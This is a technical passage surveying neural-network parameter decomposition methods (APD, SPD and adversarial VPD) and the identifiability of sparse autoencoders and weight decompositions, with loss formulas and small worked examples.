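The choice of k caused more trouble. If k is too small, one component combines several mechanisms, and if it is too large, one mechanism is split across several components. APD picks the top components over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others, but the researcher still has to set the average. Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for the value that recovered the mechanisms they already knew about, which is possible only in toy networks. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the team worked, acknowledged that the results had taken a lot of tuning and suspected that the top-k selection was mixing mechanisms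 together.

The attributions can also be badly wrong, because they extrapolate from a tiny change to complete removal. Suppose an attention head gives one token a score 10 points higher than another. The softmax function, which converts scores into shares of attention, then gives the first token 99.995%. If one component is responsible for all 10 points, removing it cuts that share to 50%. But the softmax curve is nearly flat at a 10-point gap, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.05 percentage points. A component with such a low attribution can easily fall outside the top k, and the second run then trains other components to perform its function.

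### How SPD works

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed all three of these features. Full-size components gave way to *subcomponents*, rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Here v_c is the read direction and u_c is the write direction. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers, while a full matrix takes a million. There can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. For example, a matrix that squeezes five features into two dimensions has rank two but may contain five mechanisms, one for each feature. Because every subcomponent already has rank one, SPD drops the simplicity penalty, which also removes the pressure on components to shrink.

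SPD replaces attributions and a fixed k with *causal importance*, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A subcomponent can be ablated by any amount without affecting the output if g is 0, by up to 5% if g is 0.95, and not at all if g is 1. Measuring g by trying every possible ablation would take far too long, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict it. The network's only input is v_c · a, which measures how strongly the subcomponent responds to the current activations a.

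SPD tests the predictions by acting on them. For each subcomponent it draws a random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

which can fall anywhere between g and 1 with equal probability. The masked matrix W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ then takes the place of W. If the importances are right, the output should stay about the same whatever the values of r. The mask has to be random because setting m equal to g would test only one combination, and a set of invented specialists could pass that test.

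The loss has four terms:

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_recon + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

with

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_i,j (W^l_ij − Σ_c u^l_c,i v^l_c,j)²

L_recon = (1/S) Σ_s D(f(x|W′(r⁽ˢ⁾)), f(x|W))

L_layerwise = (1/LS) Σ_l Σ_s D(f(x|W¹, …, W′^l(r⁽ˢ⁾), …, W^L), f(x|W))

L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |g^l_c(x)|^p

N is the number of weights, L is the number of matrices, and S is the number of random draws per step; one draw proved enough. The layerwise term masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal than masking all of them. With only the reconstruction terms, training could set every importance to 1 and never ablate anything. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, so they stay high only where ablation worsens reconstruction.

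This penalty discourages splitting a subcomponent into two halves that the output still needs, because each half has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles. With p = 2, an SAE could lower its sparsity penalty from 1 to ½ by splitting a latent of strength 1 into two of strength ½. Another difference from APD is that masks are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every subcomponent receives a correction on every input, including those with a wrongly low importance.

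### One masked forward pass

A small matrix is enough to show the procedure. Let W have the rows (3, −1) and (1, 0), and let the activations be a = (1.1, 1). Three subcomponents add up to W, one more than its rank. Suppose their predicted importances are 1, 0.3 and 0, and the random draws are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2:

| | Reads v | Writes u | Contribution u(v·a) | g | r | Mask m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
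| First | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2.2, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Third | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second mask, for instance, is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The contributions add up to (2.3, 1.1) without masks. The masked matrix W′ has the rows (2.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.45), and its output is (2.22, 0.67).

Whether this change matters depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the rest of the network adds the two numbers but caps the second at 0.3. The original output is then 2.3 + 0.3 = 2.6, the masked output is 2.22 + 0.3 = 2.52, and the squared error is 0.0064. Losing 35% of the second subcomponent made no difference because its contribution stayed above the cap. The whole error comes from the third subcomponent, whose read direction is not quite perpendicular to the activations. If the first subcomponent had an importance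 of 0.5 instead of 1, its mask would be 0.8 and the squared error would rise to 0.27.

Gradient attribution gives a different ranking because small changes to a number already above the cap do not affect the output. The attributions of the three subcomponents are 2.2, 0 and 0.1. With k = 2, APD would keep the first and third, which together produce 2.4, even though the first and second produce 2.5, which is closer to the true 2.6. Ablation avoids this mistake because some of the random masks reduce the second subcomponent's contribution to below the cap, where it affects the output.

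*L3D*, a method from the same period, depends even more on gradients. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it looks for sparsely active directions in parameter space that reconstruct the gradients of individual inputs rather than the weights. It can find pieces with rank above one, but it too relies on how the network responds to small changes.

### What the importances depend on

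SPD no longer requires the number of active parts to be specified, but its result now depends on β₃, the weight of the importance penalty. In the small example, suppose that p = 1, β₁ = 1, the other two importances are held fixed and there is no layerwise term. The third subcomponent's best importance is then 0 when β₃ is 0.01, but 0.85 when β₃ is 0.001, because the penalty has become too weak to justify even a small error. Changing β₃ alone therefore changes whether this subcomponent counts as idle or largely necessary.

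Bushnaq and colleagues consider β₃ much more forgiving than k. They suggest choosing it so that the error under ablation is no larger than the noise expected from superposition, and at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. They also suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and checking that SPD recovers it. But Goodfire, the AI company that SPD's developers had joined, describes the remaining sensitivity as non-trivial in its summary, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*.

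The original SPD allowed masks to fall slightly below zero to keep training from getting stuck. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen subcomponents split into too many pieces when β₃ was high, and had attributed this to the high β₃. In the later paper, they report that most of this splitting disappears when masks cannot go negative.

Backup mechanisms create a different ambiguity. Suppose that subcomponents A and B do the same job, and that the output is correct as long as their masks add up to at least 1. Importances of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½ all satisfy this. With p = 1 all three have the same penalty, and with p = 2 the even split has the lowest. With p below 1 the two uneven solutions tie for the lowest penalty, so the seed could decide which subcomponent counts as important. A high importance therefore does not mean that removing that subcomponent alone would change the output. Bushnaq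 and colleagues make the same distinction in the SPD paper, noting that networks sometimes repair themselves after an ablation.

Random masks also test average damage better than worst-case damage. Suppose an error appears only when 20 particular masks all fall below 0.1. If all 20 importances are zero, each random draw has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of triggering the error. SPD's successor uses adversarial masks to address this weakness.

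### Grouping subcomponents into components

A rank-one piece of one matrix is often too small to be a whole mechanism. Even a simple MLP mechanism reads through one matrix and writes through another, and some mechanisms may also need several dimensions. Sharkey gives the example of the days of the week, which language models can represent as points on a circle, so an operation on them is easier to describe in two dimensions than as seven separate directions. SPD therefore needs a further step that groups subcomponents into full parameter components.

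Without grouping, a comparison of repeat runs can understate how well they agree, at least where several subcomponents always act together. For example, the 2 by 2 identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices that read and write along the horizontal and vertical axes, and also of two that read and write along the diagonals. If all inputs use the whole matrix, SPD's losses don't favor either pair, so two runs could return different pairs. The cosine similarity between any matrix in one pair and any matrix in the other would be only 0.5, but the grouped component would be the same in both runs.

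The networks in the SPD paper were simple enough for the researchers to recognise groups of subcomponents by eye. Bushnaq and colleagues later added an algorithm based on description length, which merges subcomponents whose importances tend to be high together. The algorithm still requires a choice of α, which they did not tune carefully. It also compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different places in the text. One example is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts what followed it.

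Grouping subcomponents after training also has a drawback, because SPD tests each one separately during training. If two subcomponents form one mechanism, only the effect of removing them together matters, but training also penalises errors from removing just one. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this extra strictness causes problems in practice. Grouping during training might avoid it.

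Merging cannot help when a subcomponent is already too broad. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms read along different directions, v_A and v_B, but write along the same direction u. Their sum, u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ, still has rank one. If the first matters on 10% of inputs and the second on a different 10%, a single subcomponent containing both has an importance of 1 on 20% of inputs. Two separate subcomponents have the same total importance, so SPD's penalty does not favor splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their later decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations depending on whether its reading was positive or negative. They then added a penalty that falls more heavily on frequently used subcomponents.

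APD and SPD also favour mechanisms that stay within one layer. A computation that a network spreads over three layers needs pieces in at least three matrices, so both methods penalise it more than the same computation in a single layer. Two networks that run the same algorithm could receive different decompositions because they arrange it differently across layers. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure of simplicity that does not depend on this arrangement, but neither method has one.

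## Splitting weights under adversarial ablation

SPD treats subcomponents as unimportant if removing random amounts of them rarely changes the output. Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), sets a stricter standard. The output has to stay about the same whichever unimportant subcomponents one removes, wholly or partly, including in the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues published the method in May 2026, taking the V from the middle of "adversarial" because the name APD was already in use. They write the condition as

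f(x|W′(r)) ≈ f(x|W) for every r

As in SPD, r contains a number between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. The subcomponent's mask is m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is its causal importance. APD's definition of an unused component already implied this condition, but neither APD nor SPD searched for masks that violate it.

### A lookup table that passes weaker tests

Bushnaq and colleagues show why the condition has to be so strict by describing a deliberately useless decomposition. It is the extreme case of the earlier example of invented specialists, with one specialist for each training input. Each specialist has importance 1 on its own input and 0 on every other, and the leftover component that makes the sum exact has importance 0 everywhere.

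The result is a lookup table of the training data. Anyone could build it without examining the network's internals, and it would not work on new inputs. Yet it is parameter-faithful and minimal, and it reproduces the network's output on every training input.

A smaller false split shows how masks expose the problem. Suppose a network uses a single computation, with output 1, in three contexts. The decomposition invents a copy of size 1 for each context, plus a leftover of size −2 that brings the total back to 1. In the first copy's context, only that copy is important, so the masked output is

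1 + r₂ + r₃ − 2r₄

| Masks | Output |
|---|---|
| Remove everything except the first copy (every r = 0) | 1 |
| Keep everything (every r = 1) | 1 |
| Random | 1 on average, with variance 0.5 |
| Keep the other copies, remove the leftover | 3 |
| Remove the other copies, keep the leftover | −1 |

Each random r has variance 1/12, so the average squared error under random masks is (1 + 1 + 4)/12 = 0.5. Random masks therefore reveal this split, although the worst masks have a squared error of 4.

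The gap between random and worst-case masks widens when each false component consists of many pieces with separate masks. If the two other copies and the leftover each consist of 100 equal pieces, the output's variance under random masks falls to 0.005, but the worst outputs are still 3 and −1. After training without an adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

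### Searching for harmful masks

Trying every combination of masks is impossible, so VPD uses gradients to search for harmful ones. Backpropagation computes how slightly changing each r would affect the error. The search then moves each r in the direction that increases the error, resets any value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest limit, and repeats.

In the false split, suppose the search starts at r₂ = 0.6 and r₃ = r₄ = 0.5, where the output is 1.1. The gradient of the squared error is (0.2, 0.2, −0.4). A step of size 1 leads to (0.8, 0.7, 0.1), where the output is 2.3. The next step would take all three values past the limits of their range, so the search ends at (1, 1, 0), where the output is 3. A start with an output slightly below 1 would have led to an output of −1.

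A real network has tens of thousands of masks at every token, and a gradient search over them can stop at a local optimum, so the error it finds is a lower bound on the worst possible error. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out that the search tests the subcomponents together with the predictions of which ones are important.

During training, VPD carries the values of r over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per batch, because starting a new search for every batch would be slow. Training could produce a decomposition that keeps this long-running search stuck in a local optimum, so Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the result with a search that starts from fresh masks and takes more steps.

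### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance predictions together on

L_VPD = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_delta

Let n be the number of token positions in a batch, and let s_c be the sum of |g_c|^p over those positions, which measures how often subcomponent c is important. The terms and the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used are:

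| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L_adversarial | KL divergence from the original output under harmful masks | 0.5 |
| L_random | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 |
| L_importance | (1/n) Σ_c s_c | 0.0002 |
| L_frequency | (1/n) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c) | 0.0001 |
| L_delta | Average squared entry of the delta components | 10,000,000 |

Random masks keep training from stalling early on and from lowering average accuracy to guard against the worst case. SPD needed a separate run of the network for each matrix to compute its layerwise loss. VPD avoids these separate runs by masking a random selection of matrices, from one to all of them. The exponent p starts at 2, where training is easier, and falls steadily to 0.4. The weight on L_importance still needs tuning for each network. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the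 output poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active together.

The *delta component* of a matrix is whatever the subcomponents leave over:

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the weights, and Δ is the difference. Δ's importance is always 0, so the network has to work with any amount of it removed. Because Δ can have high rank, it could hold a lot of computation. The masks discourage this, and L_delta penalizes Δ's size directly. That penalty alone would not rule out the lookup table, because ordinary subcomponents that are never important could hold the invented leftover.

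To predict importance, VPD replaces SPD's many tiny networks with one large transformer that receives the activations entering every matrix, at every position in the text. For the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the transformer's dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, while the matrices it helps to split contain 28 million.

A predictor this large could compute the next token itself and pass on the answer through its choice of subcomponents. The strict condition should prevent this, because the output must stay the same when any of the rejected subcomponents are added back. How well it prevents this in practice depends on how well the search finds harmful masks.

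### Why frequent use costs extra

The frequency term discourages merging two unrelated mechanisms into one rank-one subcomponent, which is possible when they share a write direction. Suppose each mechanism is important at 100 positions in a batch of 1,000, with no overlap. The merged subcomponent has s = 200 and contributes 200 log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 to the sum in L_frequency. Two separate subcomponents contribute 2 × 100 log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332, so separating them lowers the loss.

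Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm in terms of description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent does damage in more places, so a good description has to specify that subcomponent more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. However, they chose the formula largely by experiment and do not claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

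The frequency penalty also rewards false splits. If one real computation is important at 200 positions, replacing it with two copies that are each important at 100 lowers the penalty by the same amount as a correct split would. L_importance stays the same, so only the masking losses penalize the false split. This makes the adversary more important in VPD than it would be without the frequency term.

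Mechanisms that are active on nearly every token pose a different difficulty. A commenter on the paper's forum post suggested that the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, might be active very often. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find such mechanisms. For instance, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent capture an attention layer's attention to the previous token, and both are important on almost every token. But if many circuits in the same layer were all active on every token, the method would have trouble separating them.

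### Grouping by description length

The algorithm that groups subcomponents after training scores each grouping by its description length, using APD's formula summed over all token positions. A group counts as active wherever at least one of its members is important, and its rank is the number of members. Every subcomponent starts in its own group. The algorithm repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random but mostly among the five or so merges that give the shortest description length, until one group is left. It then returns to the point where merging stopped reducing the description length.

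The random choices help the algorithm avoid poor local optima, but they also mean two runs could group identical subcomponents differently. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition method fixed and compared several measures for grouping. Mayner had predicted that a measure based on effects on the output would work best, but joint activation recovered the known mechanisms better.

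### Combining explanations of single inputs

Most explanations of a network start from one input. If the set of components S₁ explains the output on x₁ and S₂ explains it on x₂, one would like the two sets together to explain both. The strict condition should make this possible:

f(x₁|S₁) ≈ f(x₁|S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂|S₂) ≈ f(x₂|S₁ ∪ S₂)

Any component in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so adding it should leave the output on x₁ unchanged. In the false split, each copy explains a different context, but both together produce 2 in either context. With a single component for the shared computation, the output stays at 1. In principle, researchers could combine explanations in this way until they covered the whole network.

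Bushnaq and colleagues show what the adversary changes on the prompt "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and fitted new importances to find a small set that predicts this one word, first using the importances directly as masks and then using random and adversarial masks:

| | Without other masks | With random and adversarial masks |
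|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability of "her", harmful masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Some carry the subject's gender from "princess" to the next word, and others respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", but more confidently than the full model does, because they leave out pathways that favour other words. Using random masks alone gave a set of 14 subcomponents, whose probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 under harmful masks.

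Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits may be unfaithful, since most methods for finding them don't use adversarial ablation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports related evidence from transformers trained to have few nonzero weights. Pruning these models gives readable circuits that may not match the models' true computations.

The failure under harmful masks doesn't prove that each of the other 144 subcomponents has a distinct role. Some unimportant pathways in the real network may cancel each other out, and a harmful mask can remove one pathway while leaving the one that offsets it.

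### How much robustness to demand

Full robustness is too strict a requirement for networks in superposition. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) constructs a network of width D that contains many circuits of width d, with at most z active on any input. The network can hold roughly D²/(z²d²) circuits, which can be far more than the D/d that would fit if each had its own neurons. But the weights of inactive circuits remain in place, so signals from active circuits leak into them and return as noise in the next layer. The network still works because the noise mostly cancels.

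Suppose that 10,000 idle subcomponents each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output of 1, with equal numbers of each. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.03, but removing only the negative contributions shifts it by 5. A good decomposition can therefore fail the worst-case test as badly as a false one.

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish the false split from the noise example by looking for masks that do harm on many inputs. In the false split, removing only the leftover gives an output of 3 in all three contexts. In the noise example, the contributions have different signs on different inputs, so masks chosen for one input would typically shift the output on another by only about 0.07. When evaluating a decomposition, they therefore search for masks using the same r for every text in a batch.

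Sharing masks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the signs vary independently across a batch of 128 inputs, the best shared masks can still shift a typical output by about 0.35. During training, each slot in the batch has its own masks, but these carry over to new texts and change by only about 0.03 per batch, so they are hard to fit to any one text.

Trained models also show evidence of interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) calculated the direct connections between the units of a one-layer transformer. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. One of the large connections made the token "IN" promote the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection had little effect because other paths outweighed it, but masks that removed those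 paths could increase its effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it for the ablations people are likely to perform. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that are important on biology texts, and that set is unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input. They accept that idle circuits affect the output slightly, so a description that omits them is mostly faithful and much shorter.

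The robustness a decomposition needs would depend on its use. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* proposes adapting a model to a new task by training only the masks of a few relevant subcomponents. Training could reach mask combinations that random sampling would almost never produce, so this use probably needs more robustness than removing a topic does. The published VPD decomposition partly withstands 20 steps of adversarial search but fails at 160, so whether it is faithful enough depends on the standard chosen.

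## When theory allows a unique decomposition

VPD's strict condition rules out many false decompositions, but several decompositions could still meet it equally well. Two runs could then produce different ones. A method is *identifiable* if its requirements leave only one solution, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the units.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability for two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The two dictionaries must match to within a small error once one SAE's latents are reordered and their signs flipped where necessary, and so must the latents' activations on almost every input. The definition does not refer to true features, so researchers can test for identifiability without knowing them.

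### When sparse codes are unique

With a fixed dictionary, an activation vector has at most one code with k or fewer active latents if every set of 2k dictionary directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a linear combination of the others. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation vector, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and the dictionary would map it to the zero vector, which linear independence rules out.

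The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. Codes with at most k active latents are unique if the spark exceeds 2k. For example, three directions in a plane, 120° apart, have a spark of 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, because any two of the directions can produce every vector in the plane.

In high dimensions, this condition is easy to meet in principle. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 769, enough for 384 active latents. But Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out that computing the spark of a given dictionary is infeasible at scale, so researchers use simpler tests. One is *coherence*, μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Any 2k directions are independent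 if

μ(2k − 1) < 1

(Wang and colleagues give the looser condition μ(k − 1) < 1, but the three directions in the plane meet it for k = 2 without having unique codes.)

With 40 active latents, μ must be below 1/79, or about 0.013. No dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can meet this condition, because the Welch bound implies that at least one pair has a similarity of 0.033 or more. The coherence test therefore cannot confirm uniqueness for an SAE of this size, but failing the test doesn't prove that the codes are ambiguous.

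If the dictionary is also unknown, the data must contain enough different combinations of features. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) adapt a classical theorem about two dictionaries of K directions that both satisfy the spark condition. If both dictionaries exactly reproduce a suitable set of k × (K choose k)² examples, using at most k directions for each example, they must be the same up to order and scale. The number of examples is 940,800 for 16 directions with three active, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ for 4,096 directions with 40 active.

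Much less data can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues tested SAEs with 50,000 examples built from 16 known directions in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

Other theorems use different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result that holds even when the number of features is unknown, provided that each input contains few features and their directions are nearly perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the SAE solution is unique in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input contains more than one feature.

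### Why SAEs on language models miss the conditions

Nelson and colleagues identify three features of ordinary SAEs that keep these theorems from applying. ReLU and TopK SAEs allow only positive activations, so they often learn two latents with opposite directions when a single latent that took both positive and negative values would be enough. Such a pair has the highest possible coherence and a spark of 2.

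Training also does not keep latents that are active together distinct. Nelson and colleagues prove with an example that the codes can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is identical in every run. Suppose a dictionary contains the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also the pair (1, ½) and (½, 1) scaled to length one. The vector (1, 1) is then the sum of the first pair, each with strength 1, or of the second pair, each with strength about 0.75. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so TopK training favors neither, though an L1 penalty would favor the second.

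The third problem is the encoder. Finding the best sparse code is a hard search problem, and an SAE has to solve it with one matrix multiplication and a simple cutoff. Nelson and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem on artificial data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty on overlap between latents that are likely to interact, and let the encoder revise its code over five steps:

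| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| With negative activations | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Negative activations improved the dictionaries most, and the encoder improved the codes most. The penalty made little difference here, probably because random directions already overlap very little.

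Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the data accurately and their dictionaries roughly preserve the length of any combination of latents active on a pair of inputs. The proof also requires that the data vary enough and that no two latents always occur together. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, the researchers found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

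The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error goes to zero. On Pythia 160M, all four versions had errors of about 0.15 to 0.18. The version with the lowest error agreed least between runs, both in its directions and in which latents were active. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation during training, not a limit on what the encoder can express. They also warn that agreement on one distribution of inputs may not hold on another.

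### The free choice in splitting a matrix

Parameter decomposition starts from a fixed target, the weights, but this alone does not determine the parts. Write a matrix as W = UV, where the columns of U are the subcomponents' write directions and the rows of V are their read directions. For any invertible matrix R,

W = UV = (UR)(R⁻¹V)

For any invertible matrix R, the columns of UR and the rows of R⁻¹V form another set of subcomponents with the same sum. These subcomponents differ from the originals unless R only reorders them or scales each write direction and its read direction by inverse factors. Wang and colleagues describe the same freedom in an autoencoder without a sparsity constraint, where the loss determines the space that the dictionary spans but not the directions within it.

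The 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, shows what the data can add. Here are its splits along the axes and along the diagonals, with each matrix given by its rows:

| Split | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| Diagonals | (½, ½), (½, ½) | (½, −½), (−½, ½) |

On the input (1, 0), the first axis piece gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 0), so only the first is needed. The diagonal pieces give (½, ½) and (½, −½), so both are needed. If all inputs lie on the axes, the axis split needs one piece per input and the diagonal split needs two. If all inputs lie on the diagonals, the numbers are reversed.

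Suppose that the output must be exact and that removing any amount of the unimportant pieces must not change it. A piece is then unimportant only when the input is perpendicular to its read direction. This makes it possible to find every best split for several kinds of input:

| Inputs | Pieces per input, axes | Pieces per input, diagonals | Fewest possible | Splits that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
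| On the two axes | 1 | 2 | 1 | One |
| On the two diagonals | 2 | 1 | 1 | One |
| Along three directions 120° apart, one of them vertical | 5/3 | 2 | 4/3 | Three |
| In all directions | 2 | 2 | 2 | Infinitely many |

When inputs point in all directions, almost none are perpendicular to a given read direction, so any split into two pieces needs both pieces for almost every input. Sparsity therefore does not favor one split over another.

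With three equally common directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, several splits tie for best. One of them has a piece that writes d₁ and ignores inputs along d₂, and another that writes d₂ and ignores inputs along d₁. Inputs along d₁ or d₂ need one piece each, while inputs along d₃ need both, because d₃ = −d₁ − d₂. The average is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 pieces per input. A split built on d₁ and d₃, or on d₂ and d₃, does equally well. VPD's frequency penalty is also the same for all three splits, so the result would depend on the random seed.

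An SAE has no such tie on the same inputs. It can use three latents, one per direction, with only one active at a time, and the spark condition makes that code unique. The two methods differ because an encoder can switch a latent off without penalty, whereas a subcomponent contributes u(v·a) whenever the activations a are not perpendicular to its read direction v. The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries therefore do not apply directly to weights.

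No published theorem appears to give conditions under which a parameter decomposition is unique. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, for suitable ReLU networks, the function a network computes determines its weights, up to the order of the neurons and a positive scaling of each. This does not show that the weights, once known, can be decomposed in only one way. The identity matrix, for example, can be split in infinitely many ways.

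### What each constraint adds

How much sparsity narrows down the possible decompositions depends on the data. Suppose every input has the form (t, 0). The identity matrix can be split into a first piece with rows (1, a) and (0, 0) and a second with rows (0, −a) and (0, 1). For any value of a, the first piece alone gives the right output on every such input. The data therefore don't determine the value of a, although it affects the first piece's output on the untested input (0, 1).

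*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen subset of the data. A narrower subset takes less computation to explain, but it can leave more of each mechanism undetermined.

Matching the network's final output rules out sets of pieces that give the wrong answer, but it doesn't constrain anything that later layers ignore. Suppose the inputs lie on the axes again, and the next layer only adds the two numbers it receives. The second diagonal piece always writes two numbers that cancel, so it never affects the sum. Both splits now need one piece per input and tie on VPD's importance penalty. The frequency penalty favours the axis split, because each of its pieces is important half as often as the first diagonal piece.

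Another way to break the tie is to require the important pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output. *Weights Read and Write Features*, which calls its method activation-grounded parameter decomposition, writes the reconstruction for the input xₜ at token t as

ŷₜ = Σ_c g_t,c (v_c · xₜ) u_c

Comparing ŷₜ with Wxₜ detects the diagonal split, which again needs both pieces. But the pieces must then also account for detail that the network never uses, in this case the difference between the two numbers. Matching hidden activations in APD has the same drawback.

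Adversarial ablation excludes pieces that work only while others cancel them. For inputs along the three directions 120° apart, the identity matrix can be split into three pieces that each read and write along one direction, plus a leftover of −½ times the identity matrix. One piece per input then gives the right output, compared with the 4/3 needed above. But removing only the leftover makes the output 1.5 times its correct size, so this split fails the adversarial test. The three splits that need 4/3 pieces all pass perfectly, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

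### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers have tested uniqueness more directly for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In it they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

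They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each placement by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks are less ambiguous. But no network had only one interpretation, and preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one.

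The circuit test is weaker than VPD's condition because it removes everything outside the circuit at once. Many of the 85 circuits might fail if the test could restore any combination of the other neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria under which an explanation must account for the parts it leaves out. Their results show that a perfect match can establish little, but not how many parameter decompositions would pass a full adversarial test.

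### Whether one correct decomposition exists

Some researchers treat disagreement between runs as a sign of error. Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be an essential test of SAEs, partly because anyone searching for a single standard list of features must assume that runs will agree. Nelson and colleagues reason that if a network has one true mechanism, which is disputed, two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms cannot both be right.

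In their VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Elsewhere in the paper, they consider it quite possible that a network has a whole space of optimal decompositions, all of them mechanistically faithful. They think the same may be true of dictionaries, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds.

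Their reason is that neural networks are highly *degenerate*, meaning that many different weight settings work about equally well, which makes good solutions easier for training to find. This makes a single correct decomposition less plausible but doesn't rule one out. A task could have many good weight settings, each with only one best decomposition. Conversely, a single weight setting, such as the identity matrix, can have many equally good decompositions.

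Toy examples cannot show how common such ties are in language models. Varied data can remove some of them, since inputs on the axes are enough to fix the split of the identity matrix. Superposition can create ties by putting more input directions into a space than it has dimensions, as in the example with three directions. Tolerating small output errors also lets more splits qualify.

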